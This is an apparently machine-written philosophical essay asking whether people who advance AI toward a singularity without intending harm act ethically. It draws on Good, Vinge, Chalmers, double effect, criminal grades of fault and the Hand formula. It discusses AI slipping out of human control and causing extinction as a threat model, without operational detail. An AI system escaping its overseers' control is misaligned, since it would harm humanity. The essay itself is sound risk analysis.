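# Is it ethical to move toward a technological singularity without intending it?

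## What a technological singularity is and how it could be unintended

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which humans can no longer control or predict technological change, usually because machines exceed human intelligence. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) lists a cure for every known disease and an end to poverty among its possible benefits, and the end of the human race among its dangers. Most people whose work might bring a singularity closer are trying to do something else, such as sell software or publish a result. Others want a singularity, but not the harm it could bring. So if one happens and goes badly, nearly everyone who contributed will be able to say truthfully that they did not intend the harm. Whether that would excuse them, or make their actions permissible in the first place, is a moral question, and most of the relevant philosophy is not about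 computers.

### The idea and its history

The first known use of "singularity" to describe technological change is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend Ulam (1958). Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He describes the conversation in one sentence, without dating it or mentioning intelligent machines.

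The machines came from I. J. Good, a statistician. In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, remarked that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962) sketched a route to such a machine: build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby, then educate it, teach it how it works and ask it for a larger and more economical design. The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs roughly like this:

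1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

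Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before the proviso at the end, which is the only place in the argument where Good allows that things might go wrong. In 1959 Good had said more bluntly that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He still wanted to build an ultraintelligent machine, and his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

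Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described several ways it could arrive rather than tying it to a single project. It could emerge in computers, in a large network together with its users, in people working through very close interfaces with machines, or in people whose brains biologists had improved. Vinge called the event a singularity because existing models of the world stop working at that point. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first because they write specific stories about the future and kept reaching a point they could not see past.

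By the time Chalmers took up the subject, people were using "singularity" in several ways. In a loose sense, it means any ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. The argument for this possibility is that if processors double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those processors, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Physical limits would presumably stop this process well before then. Chalmers adopts a moderate sense, in which a singularity is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

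He also passes on a classification by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguishes a school of accelerating change, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, from Vinge's "event horizon" school and Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil projects present trends past the arrival of superhuman machines, which Vinge thinks nobody can do. These differences affect what a conscientious person could foresee. If Kurzweil is right, she can estimate a rough date from a chart of those trends. If Vinge is right, she can see that an enormous change is coming but not whether it will be good or bad. If Good is right, she can watch for one specific development, machines taking over the design of machines.

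### Doubts about an explosion

Chalmers restates Good's argument as a set of premises, so that a sceptic can see what she has to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after that. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades.

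Each premise also carries the rider "absent defeaters". Chalmers's defeaters include disasters such as a nuclear war, but they also include disinclination and active prevention, that is, people deciding against a singularity and stopping the research. His argument therefore does not predict an explosion whatever anyone does. It predicts one if those who are able to build such systems go on building them. (Vinge disagreed here, and thought that competition made the outcome inevitable.)

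The argument depends most on its last premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If this thesis is false, machines could improve themselves without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose that every 10 percent gain in intelligence enables the improved system to build a successor that is another 10 percent better. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. Now suppose, in a case that Chalmers raises, that a gain of 10 percent yields only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level, no matter how many generations follow.

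In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) thinks that something like the stalling series is far more likely. He argues that even fast exponential growth would take a while to produce what enthusiasts describe. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and if intelligence doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years. Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but such growth has tended not to last. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which the world's population would have become infinite by 2026 if it had kept growing in the same way.

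He gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. The chip industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014 by adding enough labour and money to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process can run at most ten times faster. Energy, capital and the size of atoms set further limits. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power had produced roughly linear gains in performance.

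Chalmers's evidence for proportionality, however, is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in design capacity, say between Alan Turing and an average person, was enough for one to design a computer and the other to design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is only one point on the curve, from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest advances had yet to be made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so the example does not establish the link between intelligence and design capacity that the argument needs.

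This is a good reply to Chalmers, and it rightly puts the burden of proof on those who expect sustained growth over many orders of magnitude. It is less reassuring about smaller gains. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not do much to stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, and a modest advance could carry machines some way past human ability. A few years of rapid progress would therefore not refute him. But even if he is right, people might still lose control gradually, without an intelligence explosion.

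Researchers have been divided for some time. A survey reported in 2017 asked authors at two leading machine-learning conferences whether the intelligence explosion argument was broadly correct. Half called this unlikely or quite unlikely, 29 percent called it likely or quite likely, and the rest put the chances at about even. More recently, Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) found present feedback loops too weak for an explosion, though stronger loops would need a new assessment.

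### Three ways of not intending it

Someone who says she never intended a singularity may mean that the possibility never occurred to her, in which case the singularity was unforeseen. Vinge wrote that the event that sets off the runaway will probably surprise people, perhaps including the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they were only tweaking some parameters. He made a similar point about people who build networks and interfaces, who are amplifying human intelligence but mostly don't recognise that they are doing so.

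She may instead mean that she knew it could happen but was pursuing a different goal. A chip designer might have read Vinge and agree that faster hardware brings the singularity nearer, but go to work because she likes designing chips. She then foresees the singularity as a possible side effect of her work without aiming for it.

Or she may want the singularity but not intend the harm it causes. This was Good's view. He hoped that people would build the machine early, although he had already named extermination as one possible outcome, and his remedy was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Someone in his position could truthfully deny intending the harm, but could not deny intending a singularity.

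The leading AI companies are now much more like Good than like Vinge's startled researchers. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that AI had passed the event horizon and that the takeoff had begun, and in July 2026 he said that the world was in the singularity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that humanity is in the "foothills" of the singularity.

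These statements differ in how strongly they show intention. Announcing that a singularity has started is not the same as aiming at one. Altman's singularity is also a fairly loose one, since he describes a single long exponential with no decisive tipping point, which sounds closer to Kurzweil's idea than to Good's. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is better evidence of intention, because a machine that does AI research is the mechanism in Good's argument, and OpenAI has set a date for building one. For the other companies, their leaders' remarks are stronger evidence of foresight than of purpose. But none of these firms can plausibly say that the idea had not occurred to it. A firm that builds ever more capable systems while its leaders talk about a singularity under way is at least not treating the event as an unwelcome by-product, though all of these firms can still say that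 they do not aim at the harm.

But thousands of people in such a company, and in the many firms that supply it or buy from it, have their own aims.

### An engineer and her coding assistant

Suppose an engineer works for a company that sells a coding assistant, a program that writes and corrects software on request. Most of her customers run ordinary businesses, but some are AI researchers. She makes the product much better at locating errors. The researchers now finish their experiments a little faster, so their next model arrives a little sooner, and that model may go into the next version of her product. She wants fewer bugs for her customers and a promotion for herself. She is not aiming at a singularity, since her plan would still succeed if AI research stopped the day after her release.

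Her product bears on the argument more directly than most software does. Chalmers points out that Good's reasoning doesn't depend on there being a single quantity called intelligence. It needs only a capacity that makes systems with more of it proportionately better at creating systems that have it, and he suggests programming ability. An explosion in programming ability would then also increase whatever goes with it, perhaps scientific reasoning, though perhaps not wisdom or happiness. So the engineer is improving, for commercial reasons, a capacity that might amplify itself.

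Suppose she has come across the argument and thinks it might be right. A colleague who wrote half the code has never heard of it, while their chief executive has heard of it and hopes it is true. All three take part in the same release, which has the same effects whatever they think or hope. If their intentions make a moral difference, it cannot be because they change the consequences of this release.

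It might lie in how people should judge them. Permissibility concerns the act, in this case whether the engineer may release the improvement. Blameworthiness concerns the person, in this case whether she deserves blame for releasing it, given what she knew, what she intended and what she could have done instead. People usually deserve blame for impermissible acts and not for permissible ones, but there are exceptions. A nurse who injects a patient from a vial that the manufacturer mislabelled does something she ought not to do, in the sense that anyone who knew the facts would stop her, but she may deserve no blame. A man who shoves a stranger out of spite, and happens to knock him clear of a falling roof tile, deserves blame even though anyone who saw the tile would have told him to shove.

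People who ask whether it is ethical to move toward a singularity without intending it often fail to separate these questions. The colleague's ignorance might excuse him without making the release any more permissible. Conversely, if the release is permissible, the chief executive's hopes would not by themselves make it wrong, though they might reflect badly on him. Philosophers disagree about how far an agent's intention affects whether an act is permissible. This disagreement matters to the engineer because her lack of a bad intention is the first thing she would mention in her own defence.

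Her other difficulty is that she does not know the odds. Writers on decisions often use "risk" for cases in which the probabilities are known and "uncertainty" for cases in which they are not. A gambler at a European roulette table faces a risk, because he knows the wheel has 37 pockets and can work out what a bet on one number will cost him on average. The engineer cannot make that kind of calculation. There has never been a singularity, so there is no record from which to take a frequency, and the figures people offer, including estimates of the chance of catastrophe, express how confident they are. Good thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not by the end of the twentieth century. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

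Some theorists deny that the distinction goes very deep, because the engineer can always ask herself which bets she would accept on an intelligence explosion, derive a probability from her answer, and use it as she would use the odds in roulette. But an equally careful colleague might arrive at a figure a hundred times larger or smaller, and they have no past cases to settle the disagreement. If she multiplies her figure by the size of the possible loss, any error in the figure will change the result by the same factor. She may fairly say that nobody knows how likely her release is to matter, but that doesn't mean the chance is small.

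## Harm that is intended and harm that is only foreseen

The engineer's first defence is that she intends no harm. The doctrine of double effect, a long-standing doctrine in moral philosophy, seems to support her. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing something good, even though she may not cause the same harm as a means to that good.

### The doctrine and its four conditions

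Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to explain why a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. Augustine had thought that a private person may not. Aquinas argued that the act has two effects, saving the defender's life and killing the attacker, and that the defender need intend only the first. But he also held that a defender who uses more force than he needs acts unlawfully, however good his intention.

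Later Catholic writers expanded this into a set of conditions. A standard version, from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. In plainer words, it runs:

1. The act itself is morally good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent does not will the bad effect, though she may permit it. If she could get the good effect without the bad one, she should.
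3. The good effect comes from the act, and not by way of the bad effect. Otherwise she would be using a bad means to a good end.
4. The good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.

The traditional Catholic ban on killing an innocent person as a means is absolute, however large the benefit. The engineer needs only a weaker, secular version, on which a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not be good enough to justify the same harm as a means.

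The usual illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. In the version in McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009), both are fighting a just war and bomb the same military facility, and in both cases the explosion destroys the children's hospital next door. Nobody on the ground could tell the two pilots apart. The strategic bomber wants to destroy the facility and knows that the children will die. The terror bomber hits the facility only because the explosion will be large enough to demolish the hospital, and he wants to kill the children to frighten the enemy government into surrendering. Many people think that the strategic bomber may be acting permissibly and that the terror bomber is not.

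### The argument for an unintended singularity

Someone whose work brings a singularity closer could apply the doctrine to herself like this:

1. Harm that an agent does not intend is easier to justify than harm that she does intend.
2. The people who are moving toward a singularity do not intend the harms it might bring.
3. So they may go on moving toward it.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The first premise is only a comparison, and a mountain can be easier to climb than Everest but still too hard for most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example. Defenders of double effect often say that a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve her pain, even if he expects it to shorten her life. (Palliative care specialists say that properly used opioids rarely do this.) But a doctor may not treat kidney stones with a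 lethal dose of morphine, even if he likewise foresees the death without intending it. The first case differs because the patient is dying anyway, her need is urgent and she consents.

McMahan mentions an asymmetry that further weakens the argument. Most people have assumed that a wrongful intention can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, but few have supposed that a good intention can make an otherwise impermissible act permissible. So a developer who shows that she intends no harm has removed one possible objection to her work but still has to answer the others.

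Under the fourth condition, she needs a reason strong enough to justify the possible harm, and how strong is a large question of its own. She also needs to have tried to reduce the harm. Aquinas implies this when he forbids unnecessary force. The political theorist Michael Walzer made it explicit in 1977, arguing that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to limit the harm. The laws of war are stricter than the philosophers' example suggests. They require attackers to take all feasible precautions and, when circumstances permit, to warn civilians before an attack that may affect them. A strategic bomber who did neither would be in the wrong even if he hated what he was doing to the hospital.

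A sound version of the argument would therefore show only that people may move toward a singularity if they have a proportionate reason and take enough care. This is much less reassuring, because people are not excused until they have shown that they meet both conditions.

### What counts as intending a harm

The second premise looks safer. A natural test is to ask whether the agent's plan would fail if the harm did not occur. The strategic bomber would be glad to find the hospital empty. An AI company would be at least as glad if its systems never hurt anyone, and its commercial success does not depend on human extinction. Someone who wanted machines to replace humanity would fail the test, but almost everyone else would pass.

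But the terror bomber may pass this test too. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the government surrenders. If they all came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have worked. Philippa Foot had raised the same difficulty with a story about cave explorers. A fat man is stuck in the only exit while flood water rises behind him, and his trapped companions have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they intended only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. The obvious response is that some harms are so close to what a person aims at that she must count as intending them as well, but Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) complain in *Quinn on Double Effect* that nobody has made it clear how close is close enough. Without such a limit, anyone can describe her intentions narrowly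 enough for the doctrine to permit what she wants to do, which is much the same complaint that Pascal made about the Jesuits.

For some of the harms that people associate with a singularity, it is hard to tell whether they are intended or only foreseen. Suppose customers buy a company's system mainly so that they can dismiss their accountants. The company does not need the accountants to lose income, since it would sell just as many copies if they all found better jobs the next morning. Their loss of income could be a side effect, like the noise from a factory, or it could be so closely tied to the dismissals that the company intends it.

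Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to avoid the question of whether a terror bomber intends deaths or only apparent deaths. He distinguishes direct agency, in which people are harmed at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something that serves his purpose, from indirect agency, in which the agent intends no such involvement or the involvement he intends does not contribute to their harm. The terror bomber's agency is direct either way, because he certainly intends his explosion to strike the civilians, and that is what harms them. Quinn thinks harmful direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency because it involves an offensive presumption "that the victim is available for one's purposes".

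On this account, even the worst outcome of a singularity counts as indirect harm. If a system that nobody can control kills people, the victims need not have been part of its makers' plans. The accountants were part of the plan, since the product exists to replace them. But Quinn applies his principle only to acts that would violate someone's rights anyway, and employees do not normally have a right never to be replaced. McMahan suggests that implied consent may also permit some harmful direct agency in market relations.

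A harder case for the company would be a public release made partly to find out how a new system fails. The users, and the people they affect, are then part of the experiment, so the company cannot call them bystanders if the system injures them. The second premise is therefore probably true of extinction, but for some lesser harms, a developer can use people in the way Quinn objects to without intending to harm them.

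Quinn's version has its own problems. Fischer and colleagues imagine that Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but Sam is in the way. Jack sends Sam to a coffeehouse with an invented story about music there, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the road. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something that served Jack's purpose, he violated Sam's right not to be deceived, and Sam died as a result. This is harmful direct agency by Quinn's definition, but the doctrine is plainly not meant for agents like Jack. Quinn could require the harm to come from the very aspect of the involvement that served the agent's purpose. But then the terror bomber again falls outside the definition, since only the appearance of death served his purpose.

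McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, proposes a repair that depends on what the agent believes. An act is potentially harmful direct agency if the agent strictly intends some effect on a person and either that effect is bad for him, or she believes that it is harmful under another description, or she believes that it is enough to cause him significant harm or a high probability of such harm. The terror bomber believes this about his bombs, but Jack did not believe it about driving to a coffeehouse. The repair works well on these cases, though it depends heavily on what counts as a "high" probability.

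### Whether intention affects what a person may do

Many philosophers now reject the first premise. Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagines a pilot who asks beforehand whether he may drop his bombs. She says it would be a "queer performance" to reply that it all depends on what he would be intending. She thinks he should look at the target and the people near it, and that there is no point in examining his own intentions. Scanlon gives a similar example in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. A commander describes a raid that will destroy a munitions plant, kill some civilians and probably weaken public support for the war. Scanlon thinks a prime minister deciding whether the raid is permissible would not ask which of these results the commander intends.

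Scanlon thinks terror bombing seems so different because people confuse two uses of moral principles. Someone deciding what to do uses them to find out which considerations count for and against an act, while someone judging another person afterwards uses them to examine how that person reasoned. The principles of war allow deadly force for a military objective, given due care and proportion, and frightening a population by killing some of it is not a military objective. A raid that does nothing else is therefore unjustified. A raid that hits a plant and also terrifies the public is permissible exactly when it would have been permissible as a raid on the plant alone. The terror bomber's intention shows that he counted the deaths in favour of the raid, which is a serious fault in his reasoning, but it is not what makes the raid wrong.

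If this is right, the engineer, her ignorant colleague and her hopeful chief executive must all get the same answer about whether the company may release the new version, and their intentions matter only in judging their character.

McMahan thinks Thomson and Scanlon have moved too fast. A conscientious person who asks what she may do has usually not formed her intention yet, so she should not look inward for it. But the terror bomber has formed his, and he can sensibly ask whether he may act on it. McMahan also answers the philosopher Frances Kamm, who argues that the terror bomber's victims have no right that he refrain merely because his reason is a bad one. He describes a passer-by who could save a man from a murderer only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of her own bones. She may stand aside. Instead, she notices that the man's organs could save several other people,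 worries that the murderer will damage them, and shoots the man in the head herself. This seems clearly wrong, even though he was about to die anyway and so seems to have no more to complain of than the children in the hospital. Anyone who agrees that it is wrong, and who holds that killing is worse than letting die, already accepts that a fact about the agent can decide what she may do when the victim ends up no worse off.

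This is a strong reply to Kamm, but it helps the engineer little, because her problem was never whether bad intentions can make an act wrong. McMahan also does not think that other people need to worry much about an agent's intentions. He imagines a commander who must choose between a well-intentioned pilot who would probably miss and an expert who would carry out the same justified raid in order to terrorise. The commander may send the expert, even though the expert will act impermissibly. By the same reasoning, a board or regulator deciding whether to stop the company's release could largely ignore the staff's motives.

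Consequentialists reject the first premise because they hold that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative, and that a death is equally bad whether it is a means or a side effect. The usual reply is that this would permit terrorism whenever it had slightly better consequences than the alternatives. Some consequentialists accept that result, and McMahan thinks most other people have good reason not to. Consequentialists are no longer the main critics of double effect, however. McMahan reports that the doctrine was the consensus until about forty years before he wrote, and that philosophers of several other schools had since joined in criticizing it and probably reduced it to a minority view. Moschella, who defends the doctrine, reports Steinhoff's objection that two cases alike in everything except intent do not differ in permissibility. A developer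 who relies on the first premise is therefore relying on a claim that many moral philosophers think is false.

### The chairman and the environment

Both sides in this dispute tend to assume that people can establish what someone intended before judging it. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested whether they do. Subjects read a story about a company chairman who starts a new program only because he expects it to make a lot of money. He also expects it to affect the environment, which he doesn't care about at all. Everything goes as he expects. In one version the program harms the environment, and in the other it helps.

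Of those who read about the harm, 82 percent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of those who read about the help said he had helped it intentionally. The chairman was equally indifferent in both versions, so the difference in the answers seems to come from whether the side effect was morally good or bad. Knobe got similar results with a second pair of stories built in the same way.

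This makes it harder to argue that a harm is permissible because it was unintended. If people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, they may already have decided that a harm was acceptable before they call it a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and into a workman. Many people would be tempted to say that he meant to kill the workman, but they would not say so of someone who diverted the trolley the same way to save five lives.

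Still, the experiment does not refute the doctrine. Knobe asked about the word "intentionally", and Scanlon observes that people use it in a wide sense for anything that someone knows she is doing. Her intention in a narrower sense is what she took to count in favour of doing it, and in that sense the chairman did not intend the harm. The wide sense alone would not explain why so few subjects said he helped intentionally. A suggestion by Richard Holton, mentioned in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, may explain this. He suggests that a person violates a norm intentionally if she does so knowingly, but complies with one intentionally only if she means to comply. If so, the subjects were keeping track of norms and were not biased. Either way, we can't learn from a survey of how people use a word whether the distinction between means and side effects ought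 to matter.

It suggests that if an AI company's leaders said they had foreseen a disaster, had not cared about it and had aimed only at profit, a large majority of the public might well say the leaders had caused it intentionally.

### When the harm is only possible

The two bombers know that civilians will die, but nobody knows that a singularity would kill people, and the doctrine is harder to apply when harm is only possible.

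McMahan compares two cases involving a small risk. In the first, a man asks his wealthy uncle to run out in the rain and roll up the car windows. He realises that there is about a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike his uncle, but ignores it as negligible, and lightning strikes. In the second, he sends his uncle out because of that chance, hoping to inherit. The risk is the same in both cases, but only the second nephew does something specially objectionable. So intention can matter a great deal even when the probability of harm is tiny. Under McMahan's revised doctrine, acting despite a merely foreseen risk is not specially objectionable until the probability of significant harm is high.

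McMahan's cases involve only one uncle, so they may not excuse the engineer, even though she is not hoping for a catastrophe and may think that her release barely changes the chance of one. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths, and anyone who calls that negligible needs a better argument than that the probability is small. The doctrine's special objection applies only to direct agency, but that would not help her much, because indirect harm still has to meet the fourth condition.

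The engineer should also be careful with the word "foresee", which suggests that she only predicts the harm. In *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, Roughley describes a woman called Gill who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks an awful hangover. Gill doesn't aim at the hangover, but if she is minimally rational, she accepts the risk of it and chooses the drunkenness and the risk together. The engineer likewise chooses better software together with whatever chance of disaster she thinks it carries. Roughley concludes that the intuitions behind double effect come instead from how probable the agent thought the harm was, which affects how far we should attribute it to her, and from what her attitudes were like. Neither requires us to ask whether she intended the harm. This account fits the present subject better than the traditional doctrine does, because the people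 involved differ far more in how likely they think a catastrophe is than in whether they want one.

Defenders of double effect sometimes say that a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation foresees the risk of death without intending it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the surgeon doesn't intend the death but does intend the risk, because he exposes the patient to the danger of the operation on purpose, hoping to save her from a greater danger. Good, who aimed at a singularity because he thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, was proposing something similar for everyone, though a surgeon normally asks the patient first. If Good was right, his proposal might be justified, but not by double effect.

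### The engineer and the four conditions

The coding assistant easily meets the first condition. Roughley argues that "the act itself" has to mean the act as the agent intends it, and the engineer intends to make a program better at finding errors. Almost anyone who contributes to AI could describe their intention just as innocently, which is a reason not to give this condition much weight.

She also does not intend the harm, and the benefits do not come from it. Her customers get fewer bugs because the program finds them. Even her chief executive meets these conditions, because he wants a singularity for what it might achieve and does not need anyone to suffer on the way. It is hard to think of a developer who would fail, but one example would be a laboratory that released a dangerous system to frighten legislators into regulating the industry. However good its purpose, it would be using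 harm as a means, as the terror bomber does.

She might fail the fourth condition, proportionality. The real but fairly modest benefits of her release, fewer bugs for her customers and a promotion for herself, must be weighed against whatever it adds to the chance of a catastrophe, perhaps by bringing some future model forward by a few days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several factors that Catholic writers weigh here, including how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how near it is and how certain it is. A catastrophe would be about as bad as any effect could be, but the other three factors are much more favorable to her because many decisions by other people lie between her release and any disaster. The doctrine provides no way of combining these factors into a verdict. Critics have long complained that the proportionality condition is vague, and that the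 principles people use to fill it in determine the verdict. The complaint is fair in her case, because the conditions peculiar to double effect barely constrain her, and the one that might stop her has a counterpart in nearly every moral theory.

She also has to look for a less harmful way to get the same benefits. The second condition already requires this, and *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), a secular defence that builds on Quinn, likewise deals with cases where the harm is the smallest that will achieve the good. Most of her customers are ordinary businesses, and she could give them the better error-finder without giving it to AI researchers on the same day. Perhaps withholding it from the researchers would achieve nothing, or would cost the company more than it could bear. But if she has never raised the matter because it might delay her promotion, she has not done what Walzer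 asks of a bomber pilot.

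## Recklessness, negligence and ignorance

People can be at fault for harms they did not intend. If a driver kills a cyclist while reading a message on her phone, few people think she is excused because she did not mean to hit anyone. Criminal lawyers distinguish such people from murderers and from one another, and their categories fit the engineer and her employers quite well.

### Four grades of fault

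The American *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes, has four grades of fault. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose provisions on fault show its influence. Suppose that a contractor knocks down an old warehouse and kills a man who was sleeping inside. Under the Code, he acts:

1. purposely, if the man's death was his conscious object, perhaps because the man was due to testify against him;
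2. knowingly, if he only wanted to clear the site but was aware that the man was practically certain to die;
3. recklessly, if he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of killing someone, perhaps after his foreman warned him that people sometimes slept there;
4. negligently, if the risk never occurred to him but should have.

The contractor is reckless or negligent only if he departs grossly from the way a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave in his situation.

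The list runs from most to least culpable. Double effect concerns the top two grades, since the terror bomber kills purposely and the strategic bomber kills knowingly. Knowledge and recklessness differ largely in how likely the person thinks the harm is, and a negligent person, unlike a reckless one, is unaware of the danger. So a developer who says truthfully that she never intended a catastrophe has ruled out only purpose. She can usually rule out knowledge as well, because few people who build AI think it is practically certain to kill anyone. But where a statute does not specify a grade, the Code makes recklessness sufficient for guilt.

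The Code also deals with people who prefer not to find out. Even if the contractor stays out of the warehouse, he counts as knowing that someone is inside if he is aware of a high probability of it, unless he actually believes that the building is empty.

Whether a risk is "substantial" depends on its nature as well as its degree, so no single figure defines it. One chance in a thousand of dropping a crane on a school is a serious risk, even though the same chance of scratching a parked car is trivial. The risk must also be unjustifiable, so a surgeon who knowingly runs a 10 percent risk of killing a patient who would otherwise die is not reckless. We therefore need some idea of how much care a developer owed before calling her reckless or negligent.

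### The Hand formula

The best-known answer comes from a case about a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 it broke loose from a pier in New York and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore the previous afternoon and later made up a story to explain his absence.

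In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the appeal judge Hand (1947) had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for its sinking. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if he omits precautions when B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no numbers into this formula. The court decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, and left him to bear a third of the loss. Hand also remarked that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so the duty has limits.

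Suppose an AI company can spend 2 million dollars on a safety test before a release. The test would reduce the chance of a 10 billion dollar loss from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, which lowers the expected loss from 10 million dollars to 5 million. Because the test costs less than the 5 million dollars it saves in expectation, the company would be negligent to skip it.

If the test cost 7 million dollars, the company would have no duty to run it, because it would cost more than it saves, even though it would cost less than the whole expected loss. The duty depends on how far a precaution lowers the probability of harm. Hand could ignore this because a bargee on board would have called for the pumps and very probably saved the barge, but no test of an AI system is that likely to prevent the harm.

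### When the loss is everyone

The formula is much harder to use when the possible loss is the human race. Suppose a court valued each life at 10 million dollars. Eight billion lives would come to 80 quadrillion dollars, and a company would have to spend up to 80 million dollars on a precaution, such as a test, that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With a loss this large, the answer depends almost entirely on a change in probability too small for anyone to measure.

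Some people think that 80 quadrillion is too low and that the loss is infinite. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, point out that an infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. The formula would then require every precaution that had any chance of helping, including an end to all AI research, and would be no use for telling good precautions from poor ones. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely he is to exist. This is a good objection to treating the loss as infinite, but it doesn't apply to very large finite losses, and a person can take extinction extremely seriously without calling the loss infinite.

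The barge owner also had evidence from which to estimate P. Barges had been breaking loose for a long time, and Hand reviewed more than a dozen earlier cases before he stated his formula. A singularity has no such record. It does not even have an obvious reference class, which is the term *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* (Placani and Broadhead) uses for the group of cases that a frequency describes. It might belong with new technologies, all of which humanity has survived so far, or with encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one, which are less reassuring.

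The formula gives an owner a reason to be careful because he expects to pay damages afterwards, but no one could sue after an extinction. A trillion-dollar company that considered only its own finances would count extinction as a trillion-dollar loss, because it can't lose more than it is worth.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He uses the example of commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in every 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that might threaten the human species.

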